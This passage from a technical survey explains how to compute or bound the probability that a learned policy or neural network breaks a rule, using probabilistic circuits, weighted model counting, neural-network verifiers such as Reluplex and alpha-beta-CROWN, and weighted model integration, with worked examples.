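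A *probabilistic sentential decision diagram* (PSDD) attaches a probability to each prime and to the undecided leaves. It then represents a whole distribution, and a program can learn the numbers from data. Hammond and Belle illustrate it with Alfred, who walks to work on a day with a 50% chance of rain and may go back for his umbrella, which makes him late half the time. He goes back with probability 0.667 if it rains and 0.444 if it doesn't. The root of his PSDD has three branches:

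- no rain and no umbrella, probability 0.278: he arrives dry and on time
- rain and no umbrella, probability 0.167: he arrives wet and on time
- umbrella, probability 0.556: he arrives dry, and late with probability 0.5

If Alfred's employer prohibits arriving wet, the violation probability is 0.167. If it prohibits arriving late, the probability is 0.556 × 0.5 = 0.278. The PSDD represents how Alfred's choice depends on the weather, which a separate probability for each variable could not do.

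### Two pedals and one choice

In the original version of the car example, "brake" and "accelerate" are separate variables with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The car must brake at a red light or behind a car, and it must do exactly one of braking and accelerating. The weighted model counting formula gives a different number for this version, although it seems to describe the same controller. Braking without accelerating contributes 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and accelerating without braking on a clear road contributes 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.0072, for a total of 0.4972.

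The formula treats the two pedals as independent coin flips, although the controller makes only one choice. It assigns probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to both being "true" and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to both being "false". These cases break the "exactly one" constraint, so 0.42 of the total probability goes to violations that the controller cannot commit. Discarding them and rescaling the rest gives 0.4972 / 0.58 ≈ 0.857, which is still wrong because the rescaled probability of "accelerate" is only about 16%, while the controller accelerates 30% of the time.

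The worked circuit from Manginas and colleagues avoids the error. It simplifies to (1 − c)(1 − r) · a + b, where b is the probability of braking, and gives 0.724. This is correct because their action network ends in a softmax, which makes the probabilities of the available actions add up to 1. Another remedy is to keep both variables and weight each action by its probability when true and by 1 when false, so that the choice is counted once.

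Manginas and colleagues require the compliance probability to stay above 0.5. By that standard, changing only how the action is encoded would take the controller from passing, at 0.724, to failing, at 0.4972.

### Learned circuits and their products

So far the predicates have been independent of each other and of the action. On real roads, red lights and queues of cars tend to occur together, and a useful controller's action depends on both. A *probabilistic circuit* can represent such dependencies. Its leaves are simple distributions over single variables, its product nodes combine independent parts, and its sum nodes form weighted mixtures of alternatives. A program can learn the structure and the weights from recorded decisions.

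Suppose the learned circuit mixes two kinds of road, each with weight 0.5. On busy roads, the light is red with probability 0.9, there is always a car ahead, and the controller accelerates with probability 0.1. On quiet roads, the three probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. Averaged over both kinds, they are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3, as in the original example. But the violation probability is 0.1 on busy roads and (1 − 0.7 × 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.36 on quiet ones, so it is 0.23 overall rather than 0.276. The probability that each variable is true is therefore not enough to compute the probability of a violation.

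The general method multiplies two circuits. One gives the probability of each assignment, and the other, compiled from the prohibition, returns 1 for compliant assignments and 0 for the rest. Summing the product over all assignments gives the compliance probability. If the product is a smooth, decomposable circuit, the sum can be computed in one pass through it.

*A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (Wang, Mauá and colleagues, 2024) shows how to build the product of two circuits node by node. Where two sum nodes meet, the algorithm multiplies every branch of one by every branch of the other. Where two product nodes meet, it multiplies the two left parts together and the two right parts together. This second step works only if both nodes divide their variables the same way. If one separates {red, car_ahead} from {accelerate} and the other separates {red} from {car_ahead, accelerate},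 the parts don't match. Circuits whose product nodes always match are called *compatible*.

Combining two compatible circuits takes time at most proportional to the product of their sizes, and the size of the resulting circuit has the same bound. A policy circuit with 10,000 connections and a constraint circuit with 1,000 could produce a circuit with ten million. If a third circuit describes the environment, the bound is also multiplied by its size.

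Two circuits built on the same vtree are compatible. Distributions in which all variables are independent are compatible with every decomposable circuit, and so are mixtures of them, like the one for busy and quiet roads. There may be no efficient way to multiply other pairs. *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* cites a proof that multiplying two deterministic, structured circuits with different vtrees is #P-hard. If a policy circuit will be audited, it therefore helps to compile the prohibition first and learn the policy on the same vtree.

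### Renormalising a policy over permitted actions

The compliance probability can also be used to correct the policy. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace the last layer of a neural network with a pair of circuits. For an input x, the network supplies the parameters of a probabilistic circuit q over outputs y. The constraint circuit c(x, y) is 1 if the output is permitted and 0 if it isn't. The layer returns

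p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y q(y | x) · c(x, y)

Multiplying by c removes the forbidden outputs, and dividing by Z(x) makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again. Z(x) is the total probability that q gave to permitted outputs, which is q's compliance probability on input x.

At a red light, the car's controller gives permitted actions a total probability of Z = 0.7, and the layer raises the probability of braking from 0.7 to 0.7/0.7 = 1. On a clear road, Z = 1 and nothing changes. The average of Z over all situations is 0.92 × 0.7 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.724, so an engineer who records Z while the layer is running also learns how often the uncorrected policy would have broken the rule. The correction fails if q gives every permitted action probability zero, because the formula then divides by zero.

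Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on tasks in which a network outputs a whole plan or ranking at once. In one, the network must find the path with the lowest total weight across a 12 × 12 map from the game Warcraft II. An ordinary network classified 97.7% of the map squares correctly, but only 56.9% of its outputs were connected paths. An extra training penalty for invalid outputs raised that share to 61.2%, and the layer raised it to 100%. The share of outputs that matched the reference path exactly rose from 55.0% to 78.2% with the layer. On a smaller path-finding task, the same penalty raised the share of valid outputs from 7.0% to 75.2%, and the layer reached 100%.

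The penalty in these experiments grows as Z falls, so both methods use Z. But a network trained with the penalty can still give forbidden outputs some probability on a new input, whereas the layer always gives them zero probability. The layer guarantees only that outputs satisfy the written formula, so a valid path may still be a bad one.

### Models of moral decisions

Hammond and Belle learned PSDDs of decisions in three domains. For lung cancer, they generated 100,000 artificial cases from a published model of which tests and treatments to choose. For teamwork, they used 7,446 records from a game in which people assign tasks to virtual workers. They also ran their own survey on the trolley problem. For each of 30 pairings of potential victims, ranging from a pet to a crowd of a hundred, participants chose whether to do nothing, flip a switch, push someone onto the track or sacrifice themselves.

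Hammond and Belle wrote the constraints as propositional formulas and compiled them into an SDD before fitting the probabilities to the data. Most constraints encode facts, such as that nobody is on both tracks or that the participant survives unless they sacrifice themselves. A few of the medical ones encode policy, such as that a negative result on an invasive test leads to surgery. In the trolley model, the constraints left 180 possible assignments out of more than eight million. All three models were smaller than PSDDs learned without constraints (134 parameters against 436 for lung cancer) and fitted held-out data better.

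If a prohibition is compiled into the model, violating it has probability zero under that model, regardless of the recorded decisions. To measure compliance, an auditor must therefore leave that rule out of the constraints and then compute the probability of a violation from the model. Hammond and Belle mention this use, though their experiments are about blame.

The violation probability is also exact only for the learned model. The learning procedure uses smoothing, which gives some probability to combinations that never occur in the data, so every strategy in the teamwork model has a non-zero probability. If nobody in the records broke a rule, the computed probability of violating it would mostly reflect the amount of smoothing.

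Blame needs more than the probability of an outcome. Hammond and Belle take their definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. The blame for choosing action a over a′, when the bad outcome is φ, is

δ · (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here δ is how much action a raises the probability of φ, c is the expected cost of an action, and N sets how much cost counts as an excuse. Alfred's detour for the umbrella raises his chance of being late by 0.5. The detour has an expected cost of 0.5, while going without the umbrella has an expected cost of 1, so with N = 2 his blame for being late is 0.5 × 1.5 / 2 = 0.375.

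The formula depends on what would have happened if Alfred had acted differently, the kind of information Ashton found missing from the record of a single run. Hammond and Belle obtain it from the PSDD by assuming that the recorded variables include everything that influences both the decision and the outcome. The calculation can be wrong if, for example, Alfred also looks out of the window for his bus and nobody records what he sees. It can also be slow, because each query takes time proportional to the PSDD's size and the blame formula may need a number of queries exponential in the number of variables.

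For all 30 trolley pairings, the model's most probable decision was the one most survey participants chose. But the model had learned from the same survey, which supplied about twelve answers per pairing, so the agreement mainly shows that it fitted its data. Hammond and Belle had no human ratings of blame to compare with, so they checked whether the model's blame scores changed in a plausible direction. Blame for the death of one's family after flipping the switch rose from 0.264 to 0.554 when the probability that the family was on the side track rose from 0.3 to 0.6. They concede that a proper test might need an extensive survey of opinions.

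### Searching for a situation with a high violation probability

An auditor may want to know whether any permitted situation makes a violation more likely than some threshold. Li, Jiang and Xue (2025) address problems of this form in *An Exact Solver for Satisfiability Modulo Counting with Probabilistic Circuits*. The solver searches for values of the variables x that satisfy a formula φ(x) and make the sum Σ_y f(x, y) reach a threshold q. The variables y are random, and f gives the probability of each combination.

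Earlier exact solvers alternate between a program that proposes a complete assignment to x and one that computes its probability. If the probability is too low, the first program proposes another, and when no solution exists it may have to try them all. Koco-SMC, the solver by Li and colleagues, compiles f into a smooth, decomposable circuit and computes bounds each time a variable in x is set. A leaf whose variable is already set receives its exact probability. A leaf whose variable is not yet set receives the larger of its two probabilities for the upper bound and the smaller for the lower bound. A leaf for a variable in y receives 1. One pass up the circuit then bounds the total for every way of setting the remaining variables in x.

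The car example shows how this saves work. Suppose the solver must determine whether any one combination of light and traffic contributes at least 0.1 to the violation probability. If it first sets "red" to false, the upper bound is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.096, which is too low whatever the traffic. The solver records that "red" must be true and never returns to that half of the search. With "red" true, the bounds are 0.036 and 0.144, so it continues. Setting "car ahead" to true gives exactly 0.144, which exceeds 0.1, so the search ends.

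Li and colleagues built 1,350 test problems by combining 50 probabilistic models from inference competitions with graph-colouring formulas. Koco-SMC solved about 80% of them within 20 minutes, while the other exact solvers solved about 40% in three hours. Its advantage was greatest on problems with no solution. On easy problems it was slower than average, because compiling the circuit took longer than the search. The practical applications were a supply chain and delivery routes, so the results don't show how large a trained policy's circuit would be or how long the solver would take on it.

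### What compilation costs

Van den Broeck and Choi (2023), in the tutorial *Logic & Probabilistic Circuits*, call a type of query tractable if a computer can answer it exactly in time polynomial in the size of the model. For a compiled prohibition, the model is the circuit, which may be far larger than the formula. Compilation can't remove the difficulty of a #P-hard problem, so for some formulas the compiler runs out of time or memory before it produces a circuit to query.

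The circuit's size depends more on how the variables are connected than on how many there are. *Treewidth* measures this connectivity in a graph that links two variables if they occur in the same clause of the formula. It is low if the graph resembles a tree and high if the graph is densely connected. *On complexity of restricted fragments of Decision DNNF* (2025) states that a formula of treewidth k has a structured circuit of at most 2ᵏ times the formula's size. At a treewidth of 20, roughly the practical limit that Van den Broeck and Choi give for exact inference in graphical models, this bound is about a million times the formula's size.

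Ahmed and colleagues compiled rules of the form "every cat is an animal" for hierarchies of up to 4,130 classes and could use the circuits directly. Their Warcraft map has only 144 squares, but the compiled constraint reached a size of 10¹⁰ because whether a path is connected depends on all the squares together. A list of separate prohibitions on single actions probably resembles the hierarchy more than the map, but a prohibition on whole plans may not.

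If an exact circuit is too large, a smaller circuit that approximates the policy might be enough. The natural measure of error is *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Violating a prohibition is an event, so if a circuit is within distance ε of the policy, the violation probability it gives for any prohibition is off by at most ε.

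Leland and Choi (2025) proved in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits* that finding a model that approximates a given distribution to within ε is NP-hard for any ε below 1/4, if the model must be able to quickly compute the probabilities of subsets of its variables. The proof starts from an arbitrary logical formula f and adds a variable Y. The permitted assignments are the solutions of f when Y is true, plus a single assignment in which Y is false. Under the uniform distribution over these assignments, Y is true with probability 0 if f has no solution and at least 1/2 if it has one. An approximation with error below 1/4 is accurate enough to distinguish the two cases, so a fast method for always finding one would also give a fast way to decide whether any logical formula has a solution.

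The second result is that, for certain distributions over n² variables, a decomposable circuit of size about n² is enough, but any circuit that is also deterministic must be exponentially large in n, even to approximate the distribution to within about 1/16. The designer of a policy circuit can often avoid this exponential growth, because computing the violation probability requires determinism only in the constraint circuit. Without determinism in the policy circuit, however, there is no general fast way to find the most probable violation.

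Both are worst-case results, and a particular policy may have a small circuit. But even a good approximation can be useless for rare violations. A circuit within a total variation distance of 0.01 from the policy can't distinguish a violation probability of zero from one of 0.01, and Leland and Choi show that the ratio between an event's true and approximate probabilities can be arbitrarily large even when that distance is small.

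### Partial circuits that give a guaranteed range

*Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (Lucile Dierckx, Alexandre Dubray and Siegfried Nijssen, AIhub, 2026) describes a method for bounding the weighted model count when a compiler runs out of time. The assignments that the compiler has already found to satisfy the formula form one circuit, whose value is a lower bound on the count. The assignments it has found to violate the formula form another, and subtracting the probability of those assignments from 1 gives an upper bound. Keeping both circuits adds almost nothing to the running time.

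Dierckx and colleagues developed the method to train neural networks on logical rules. They found that training on the lower bound alone could push some of the network's parameters in the wrong direction, even when the bound was close to the true value, and that using both bounds limits this error. The bounds can be loose, and tightening them may take a long time for complex formulas.

For verification, a loose range is often enough. Suppose the compiler stops partway through the car example. It has found that every case without acceleration complies, so the probability of compliance is at least 0.7. It has also found that accelerating at a red light is always a violation, with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so the probability of compliance is at most 0.82. The violation probability is therefore between 0.18 and 0.30. The controller fails if the highest violation probability allowed is 0.1,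 and passes if it is 0.35. The compiler needs to continue to the case where the car accelerates at a green light only if the limit is between 0.18 and 0.30.

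## Searching all inputs of a neural network for a violation

A neural network that steers an aircraft takes distances, angles and speeds as input. These can have infinitely many values, so nobody can list the forbidden combinations and add up their probabilities. Most verifiers for such networks check only whether a violation exists. They can cover infinitely many inputs by treating the input as an unknown in a system of equations and inequalities.

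### The network and the violation as one formula

A very small network can illustrate the main methods. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU units, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU(s) is max(0, s). The prohibition is that y must never exceed 1.5. The output is just the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1, but a verifier has to establish this from the weights.

The encoding gives each unit one variable for its value before the ReLU and another for its value after it. It then adds the range of allowed inputs and the *negation* of the prohibition:

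a = x ∧ b = −x ∧ p = max(0, a) ∧ q = max(0, b) ∧ y = p + q ∧ −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 ∧ y > 1.5

Any solution (SAT) contains a counterexample, a value of x at which the network breaks the rule, and anyone can check it by running the network on x. If there is no solution (UNSAT), the network obeys the rule on every input the formula covers. When a policy scores several actions and takes the best one, the last part of the formula instead requires the forbidden action to have the best score.

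### Solving the formula by cases

Everything in the formula is linear except the two ReLUs, each of which is either active (a ≥ 0 and p = a) or inactive (a ≤ 0 and p = 0). Once a solver has chosen a case for every ReLU, only linear constraints remain, and the simplex algorithm can find a solution or show that none exists. The small network has four combinations of cases. If both ReLUs are active or both are inactive, x and y must be 0. If only one is active, y equals x or −x, which is at most 1. None of the four allows y > 1.5, so the network is safe. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

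A *satisfiability-modulo-theories* (SMT) solver is designed to avoid checking most combinations of cases. One part uses true/false logic to choose cases, and another checks whether the arithmetic still has a solution. If three of the choices together leave no solution, the solver rules out every combination containing those three.

*Mixed-integer programming* represents each choice by a variable d that must be 0 or 1. If M is a constant at least as large as any value a can take in either direction, p = max(0, a) becomes

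0 ≤ p ≤ M·d,  a ≤ M·d,  a − M·(1 − d) ≤ p ≤ a + M·(1 − d)

Setting d to 1 forces p = a, and setting it to 0 forces p = 0 and a ≤ 0. The solver first lets d take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear and easy to solve. The maximum of y in this relaxed problem is an upper bound on the true maximum. If the bound is too high to rule out a violation, the solver branches, treating d = 0 and d = 1 as separate cases.

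The choice of M greatly affects how tightly the relaxed problem bounds y. For the small network with M = 1, the relaxed problem shows that y is at most 1, so the solver doesn't need to branch. With M = 10, it shows only that y is at most 10. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026), better algorithms and hardware have together also made general-purpose solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

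### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Finding a violating input is NP-hard because ReLU networks can imitate logical formulas. The proof by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, builds "or" out of a single ReLU. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network assembled from such pieces can reach a certain output only if the formula it imitates has a solution.

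Their algorithm, Reluplex, puts off splitting into cases. It lets variables temporarily break the ReLU rule and repairs them one at a time, splitting a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times. To check whether the small network can output at least 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1, Reluplex starts with every variable at 0 and raises y to 0.5. Now y = p + q fails, so it raises p to 0.5. That breaks p = max(0, a), so it raises a to 0.5, and then x to match. Finally it sets b to −0.5, which is consistent with q = 0. Every constraint now holds, so Reluplex has found the solution x = 0.5 without splitting.

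The main test was on the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Engineers had first stored the system's advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which they worried was too large for certified aircraft hardware. The networks that could replace the table take up less than three megabytes. Each has 300 ReLUs and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier verifiers built for neural networks had handled only very small ones, for example with 10 to 20 hidden units.

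Each solver had four hours for each of eight simple problems about two of the networks. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any of them. The mixed-integer solver Gurobi solved three, and none of the four general SMT solvers solved more than two. But Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi a "very large" M, which probably put it at a disadvantage.

Reluplex then checked ten properties. It proved that none of the 42 networks tested on one property ever advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Another property caps the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in a total of about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. It also found a real fault when checking one property. Simulations had shown the same fault, and the engineers planned to fix it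 by retraining.

Another set of violations showed a problem with the property itself. The property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow, and 35 of 36 networks violated it. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. A verifier can't determine whether the policy or the property is wrong, so someone has to examine the counterexamples.

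### Bounds that hold for every input

*Bound propagation* starts without splitting the problem into cases. Its simplest form, interval propagation, pushes a range of values through the network layer by layer. In the small network, x lies in [−1, 1], so a and b do too. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each range puts p and q in [0, 1], and adding them puts y in [0, 2]. This range is correct but too wide to prove the constraint, because it includes values above 1.5. As in the earlier x − x example, the method doesn't account for p and q depending on the same x.

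*Linear bound propagation* keeps each bound as a function of the input. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) lies on or below the straight line from 0 to 1, so

p ≤ (x + 1)/2 and q ≤ (1 − x)/2

When the verifier adds these inequalities, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the network safe. The verifier can choose the slope of each lower bound, since ReLU(x) ≥ s·x is true for every s between 0 and 1. Some verifiers adjust these slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of optimisation that trains networks, to tighten the final bound.

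If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can divide the inputs and try again. Splitting the small network's input at x = 0 is enough even for plain intervals. For x in [0, 1], p lies in [0, 1] and q is 0, so y lies in [0, 1]. For x in [−1, 0], p and q swap roles and y again lies in [0, 1]. The two halves cover every allowed input and neither reaches 1.5, so the network is safe. *Branch-and-bound* repeats this as often as necessary:

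1. Compute bounds for a region of inputs. If they rule out a violation, discard the region.
2. Otherwise, try some actual inputs from the region. If one breaks the rule, report it and stop.
3. Otherwise, split the region and start again with each part.

If the rule had forbidden y above 0.9, the first step would fail for every region that includes x = 1, and the second step would find a counterexample there.

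Splitting on inputs works best when there are few of them. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs gives 32 regions, but a small colour image has 3,072 inputs, so halving each range gives 2³⁰⁷² regions. For large ReLU networks, verifiers therefore usually split on whether a particular ReLU is active. Once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear and the solver can check exactly for a violation, so this method is complete for ReLU networks. Verifiers rarely have to split every ReLU, because each split tightens the bounds on other units. Katz and colleagues combined bounds with their solver and often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs settled the rest.

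### Bounding a constraint circuit attached to networks

Manginas and colleagues extend bound propagation to logical rules that involve several networks. In their driving system, one network looks for red lights and cars ahead in a dashcam image, and another decides whether to brake or accelerate. Their output probabilities are the inputs to the compiled circuit for the car's prohibition, (1 − c)(1 − r)·a + b, which returns the probability of compliance. Since the circuit only adds, subtracts and multiplies, a verifier can treat it as extra layers on top of the networks. For a given image, the verifier computes how far the compliance probability could fall if every pixel changed by up to ε. The image counts as *robust* if the probability is guaranteed to stay above 0.5, which is a lenient standard for a safety rule.

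Computing the exact range of the circuit's output is hard. Suppose the verifier has a range for each of the n probabilities that enter the circuit. The circuit computes a polynomial in which no variable is multiplied by itself, so if all the probabilities except one are fixed, the output is linear in the remaining one and its highest and lowest values occur at the ends of that probability's range. Repeating this argument for each probability shows that the overall extremes occur when every probability is at one end of its range. That leaves 2ⁿ combinations to compare, and each requires a weighted model count, which is #P-hard for an uncompiled formula. Manginas and colleagues conclude that the problem is NP^#P-hard, or roughly as hard as a search in which checking each candidate means solving a counting problem. Compiling the formula in advance makes each count fast, but the search over combinations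 remains NP-hard.

The argument is informal, since the number of combinations shows only that one method is slow, but a special case supports the conclusion. In this case, some probabilities range from 0 to 1 and the others are fixed at 1/2. Finding the maximum then means choosing true or false for each variable in the first group to maximize the probability that the formula holds when fair coin flips decide the second group. Complexity theorists already knew that this problem is NP^#P-hard.

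Manginas and colleagues measured the effect of approximation on a task that sums handwritten digits. A network with 98% accuracy reads each digit, and a circuit computes the probability of every possible sum, so adding digits enlarges the circuit but not the network. They compared a relaxed method, which uses interval propagation through both the network and the circuit, with one that uses interval propagation only for the network and then uses the Gurobi solver to compute the exact range through the circuit.

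At ε = 0.001, the two methods certified almost the same share of examples. Both certified 90.60% with two digits, while with five digits the exact variant certified 78.31% and the relaxed one 76.67%. The relaxed method's average range for the probability of the correct sum was also slightly wider, at 0.716 to 0.958 compared with 0.731 to 0.928. But at ε = 0.01, the exact variant verified no examples with five or six digits in 72 hours, even though Gurobi could use up to 1,024 threads. The relaxed method finished every test on one thread. Marabou, an SMT-based verifier that couldn't process the whole system, took 314 seconds per image for the digit network alone.

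The exact variant is exact only for the circuit, because it still starts from interval bounds on the network. These bounds also ignore links between outputs. Suppose that, in the driving system, the probability of a red light is 0.6 and of a car ahead 0.8, while the probability of braking is between 0.6 and 0.8 and that of accelerating between 0.2 and 0.4. If each action's probability can vary independently, the lowest compliance probability is 0.616, with braking at 0.6 and accelerating at 0.2. But the two actions' probabilities must add up to 1, so the true minimum is 0.632.

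For the driving test, Manginas and colleagues selected 3,143 dashcam frames in which the car obeyed the rule, and trained two six-layer networks on 80% of them. These are the results for the test frames:

| Largest change to any pixel (ε) | Frames certified robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

Each frame took about 0.09 seconds at every ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit camera can record is about 0.004, and the method certified nothing at a quarter of that. Interval bounds become loose in deep networks, so this failure doesn't show that the system would break the rule. Manginas and colleagues suggest using tighter bounds and training the networks to be easier to verify.

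### What verifiers can solve in 2026

The annual neural-network verification competition, VNN-COMP, runs tools on hardware of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The main track in July 2026 had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. α,β-CROWN combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. For smaller networks it adds mixed-integer programming, using the bounds from propagation to set tight values for M.

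α,β-CROWN had also won the year before. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, include its developers' description of a new technique that discards parts of a region already known to be safe, which more than halved the running time for some proofs that a controller is stable.

These are some of α,β-CROWN's results from 2026:

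| Networks | Property | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Ten rules about advice | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Controllers with safety certificates | One step never leaves a safe set | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft taxiing | Output stays close to a simpler controller's | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Database and video-streaming software | Limited error, monotonicity | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
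| VGG-16 image classifier | Label survives pixel changes | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | Label survives pixel changes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | Label survives pixel changes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | Label survives pixel changes | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

Results on ACAS Xu show how much faster the tools have become. In 2017, Reluplex took more than two and a half hours per network, on average, to prove the property that caps the "clear of conflict" score. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN solved many of them in about two seconds each.

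The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of its problems change only one pixel, which probably leaves most ReLUs in the same case. Transformers also multiply their internal values together and use softmax, so splitting on ReLUs is not enough to make them linear. The transformer and CIFAR-100 problems exclude images that simple bounds could already verify, so the scores on them describe hard cases. On 60,000 ordinary problems for image networks trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN left only 5% unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

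Verifiers can now also check some rules that compare two executions. A new file format lets one problem refer to several networks or to several uses of the same network. The 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity problems for ACAS Xu, and four tools found a counterexample to every one.

A proof from one of these tools is only as reliable as the tool's code. The organisers check every counterexample by running the network, but they don't require evidence for a claim that a network is safe. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the next best tool proved 123. The designers of the transformer benchmark had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so this benchmark can't expose false proofs well. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. To catch such errors, the competition includes networks built from logical formulas with known answers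 and networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, one of which even α,β-CROWN got wrong.

Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems without a recorded error. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, a tool in which a language model writes the software. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for tools to output proofs of safety that can be checked separately. Such proofs would matter more as fewer people read the verifiers' code.

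### What a proof about one decision leaves open

A proof covers only the region of inputs in its formula. For example, the ACAS Xu result about an approaching aircraft straight ahead applies only at distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead. When the inputs are images, even describing the right region is hard. The competition's taxiing problems avoid this by placing an image generator in front of the controller, so that the verifier searches over the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. The proof then covers every image the generator can produce, but these may not include some real conditions, such as a wet runway at dusk.

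A rule about single decisions may also fail to prevent the accident it was written for. A network that never advises "clear of conflict" could alternate between advising left and right turns, so that the aircraft flies roughly straight towards the other one. Katz and colleagues leave open whether following the networks' advice avoids collisions, because this depends on how both aircraft move. The controllers with safety certificates in the competition do include a model of motion. If every state in a safe set leads to another state in the set after one step, a system that starts in the set can never leave it. A verifier can check this condition with a single-step query. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model of motion.

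Most of these proofs also assume that the policy always takes its best-scored action. A policy that samples from a softmax gives every action some positive probability, so every such policy can accelerate at a red light. Instead of checking whether a violation is possible, a verifier can bound the probability of the forbidden action in one decision. Even with a bound of 0.001, a violation could still be almost certain over 10,000 independent decisions.

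## Probabilities and guaranteed ranges over continuous inputs

A controller that brakes for nearby obstacles and otherwise accelerates has to switch between the two at some distance. Suppose it switches at 30 metres, and a rule says that a one-centimetre error in the measured distance must never change the action. The controller breaks this rule at 29.995 metres, and any other controller that uses both actions would break it somewhere. A yes/no verifier would report a counterexample that the engineer could have predicted. It is more useful to know how often the distance is within one centimetre of 30 metres. If 2% of readings fall in each metre around the switch, 0.04% fall in that two-centimetre band.

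Morettin and colleagues argue that, for classifiers in general, no proof of robustness for every input can succeed if inputs next to the boundary between two classes have nonzero probability. They therefore require the postcondition to hold with probability at least k, rather than always, when the precondition holds.

### Weighted model integration

Weighted model counting adds up the probabilities of true/false assignments. It can't be applied directly to a distance or a speed, because a continuous variable has infinitely many values and each one usually has probability zero. A *density* describes how the probability is spread out, and integrating it over a region gives the region's probability. *Weighted model integration* (WMI) combines the two operations:

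1. List every combination of truth values, for the formula's predicates and inequalities, that satisfies the formula and that some actual numbers can produce. When the inequalities are linear, each combination describes a region with flat sides.
2. Integrate the weight over each region.
3. Add up the results.

With μ for a combination and w for the weight, this is

WMI(Δ, w) = Σ_μ ∫_μ w(x) dx

Morettin and colleagues give an example with two numbers x and y between 0 and 1 and a true/false variable A. The formula Δ requires x + y ≤ 1 whenever A is true. The line x + y = 1 cuts the square of possible values into two triangles. A can be false in both triangles but true only in the lower one, so there are three regions. The weight is x in the lower triangle and 1 in the upper one, multiplied by y wherever A is false.

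| A | Region | Weight | Integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | x + y ≤ 1 | x | 1/6 |
| false | x + y ≤ 1 | xy | 1/24 |
| false | x + y > 1 | y | 1/3 |

The total is 1/6 + 1/24 + 1/3 = 13/24. Weights don't have to add up to 1, so a probability is a ratio of two integrals. The probability that A is true, given the formula, is (1/6) / (13/24) = 4/13, or about 31%.

A verification query has the same form. If Δ_I is the precondition and Δ_O the postcondition, the probability of compliance is

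P(Δ_O | Δ_I) = WMI(Δ_I ∧ Δ_O, w) / WMI(Δ_I, w)

The weight w includes the input distribution. For a deterministic network, the ReLU encoding sets the weight to zero for every input-output pair that the network would not produce. For a stochastic policy, the weight can also include the policy's own probabilities.

The violation probability can be calculated by hand for the two-ReLU network from the previous section, whose output is the absolute value of x. Suppose x is uniform between −1 and 1, with density 1/2, and outputs above 0.9 are forbidden. Inputs above 0.9 or below −0.9 violate this constraint. Each of these two regions has length 0.1 and probability 0.05, so the violation probability is 0.1. Under the precondition x ≥ 0.5, which has probability 0.25, it is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. If inputs near zero are more common, with density 1 − |x|, the violation probability without the precondition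 falls to 0.01.

### An accurate classifier with several faults

To demonstrate such queries, Morettin and colleagues invented a population in which income depends on hours worked per week, years of experience and hourly wage. In one version of the data, women tend to have lower hourly wages. A network with two hidden layers of eight units predicted whether someone earns more than $35,000 a year. Sex was not one of its inputs. The input distribution was also learned, using a decision tree that divides the population into boxes and gives each box a constant density. The network reached about 90% accuracy on both versions of the data, and an exact WMI solver computed several of the network's properties during training.

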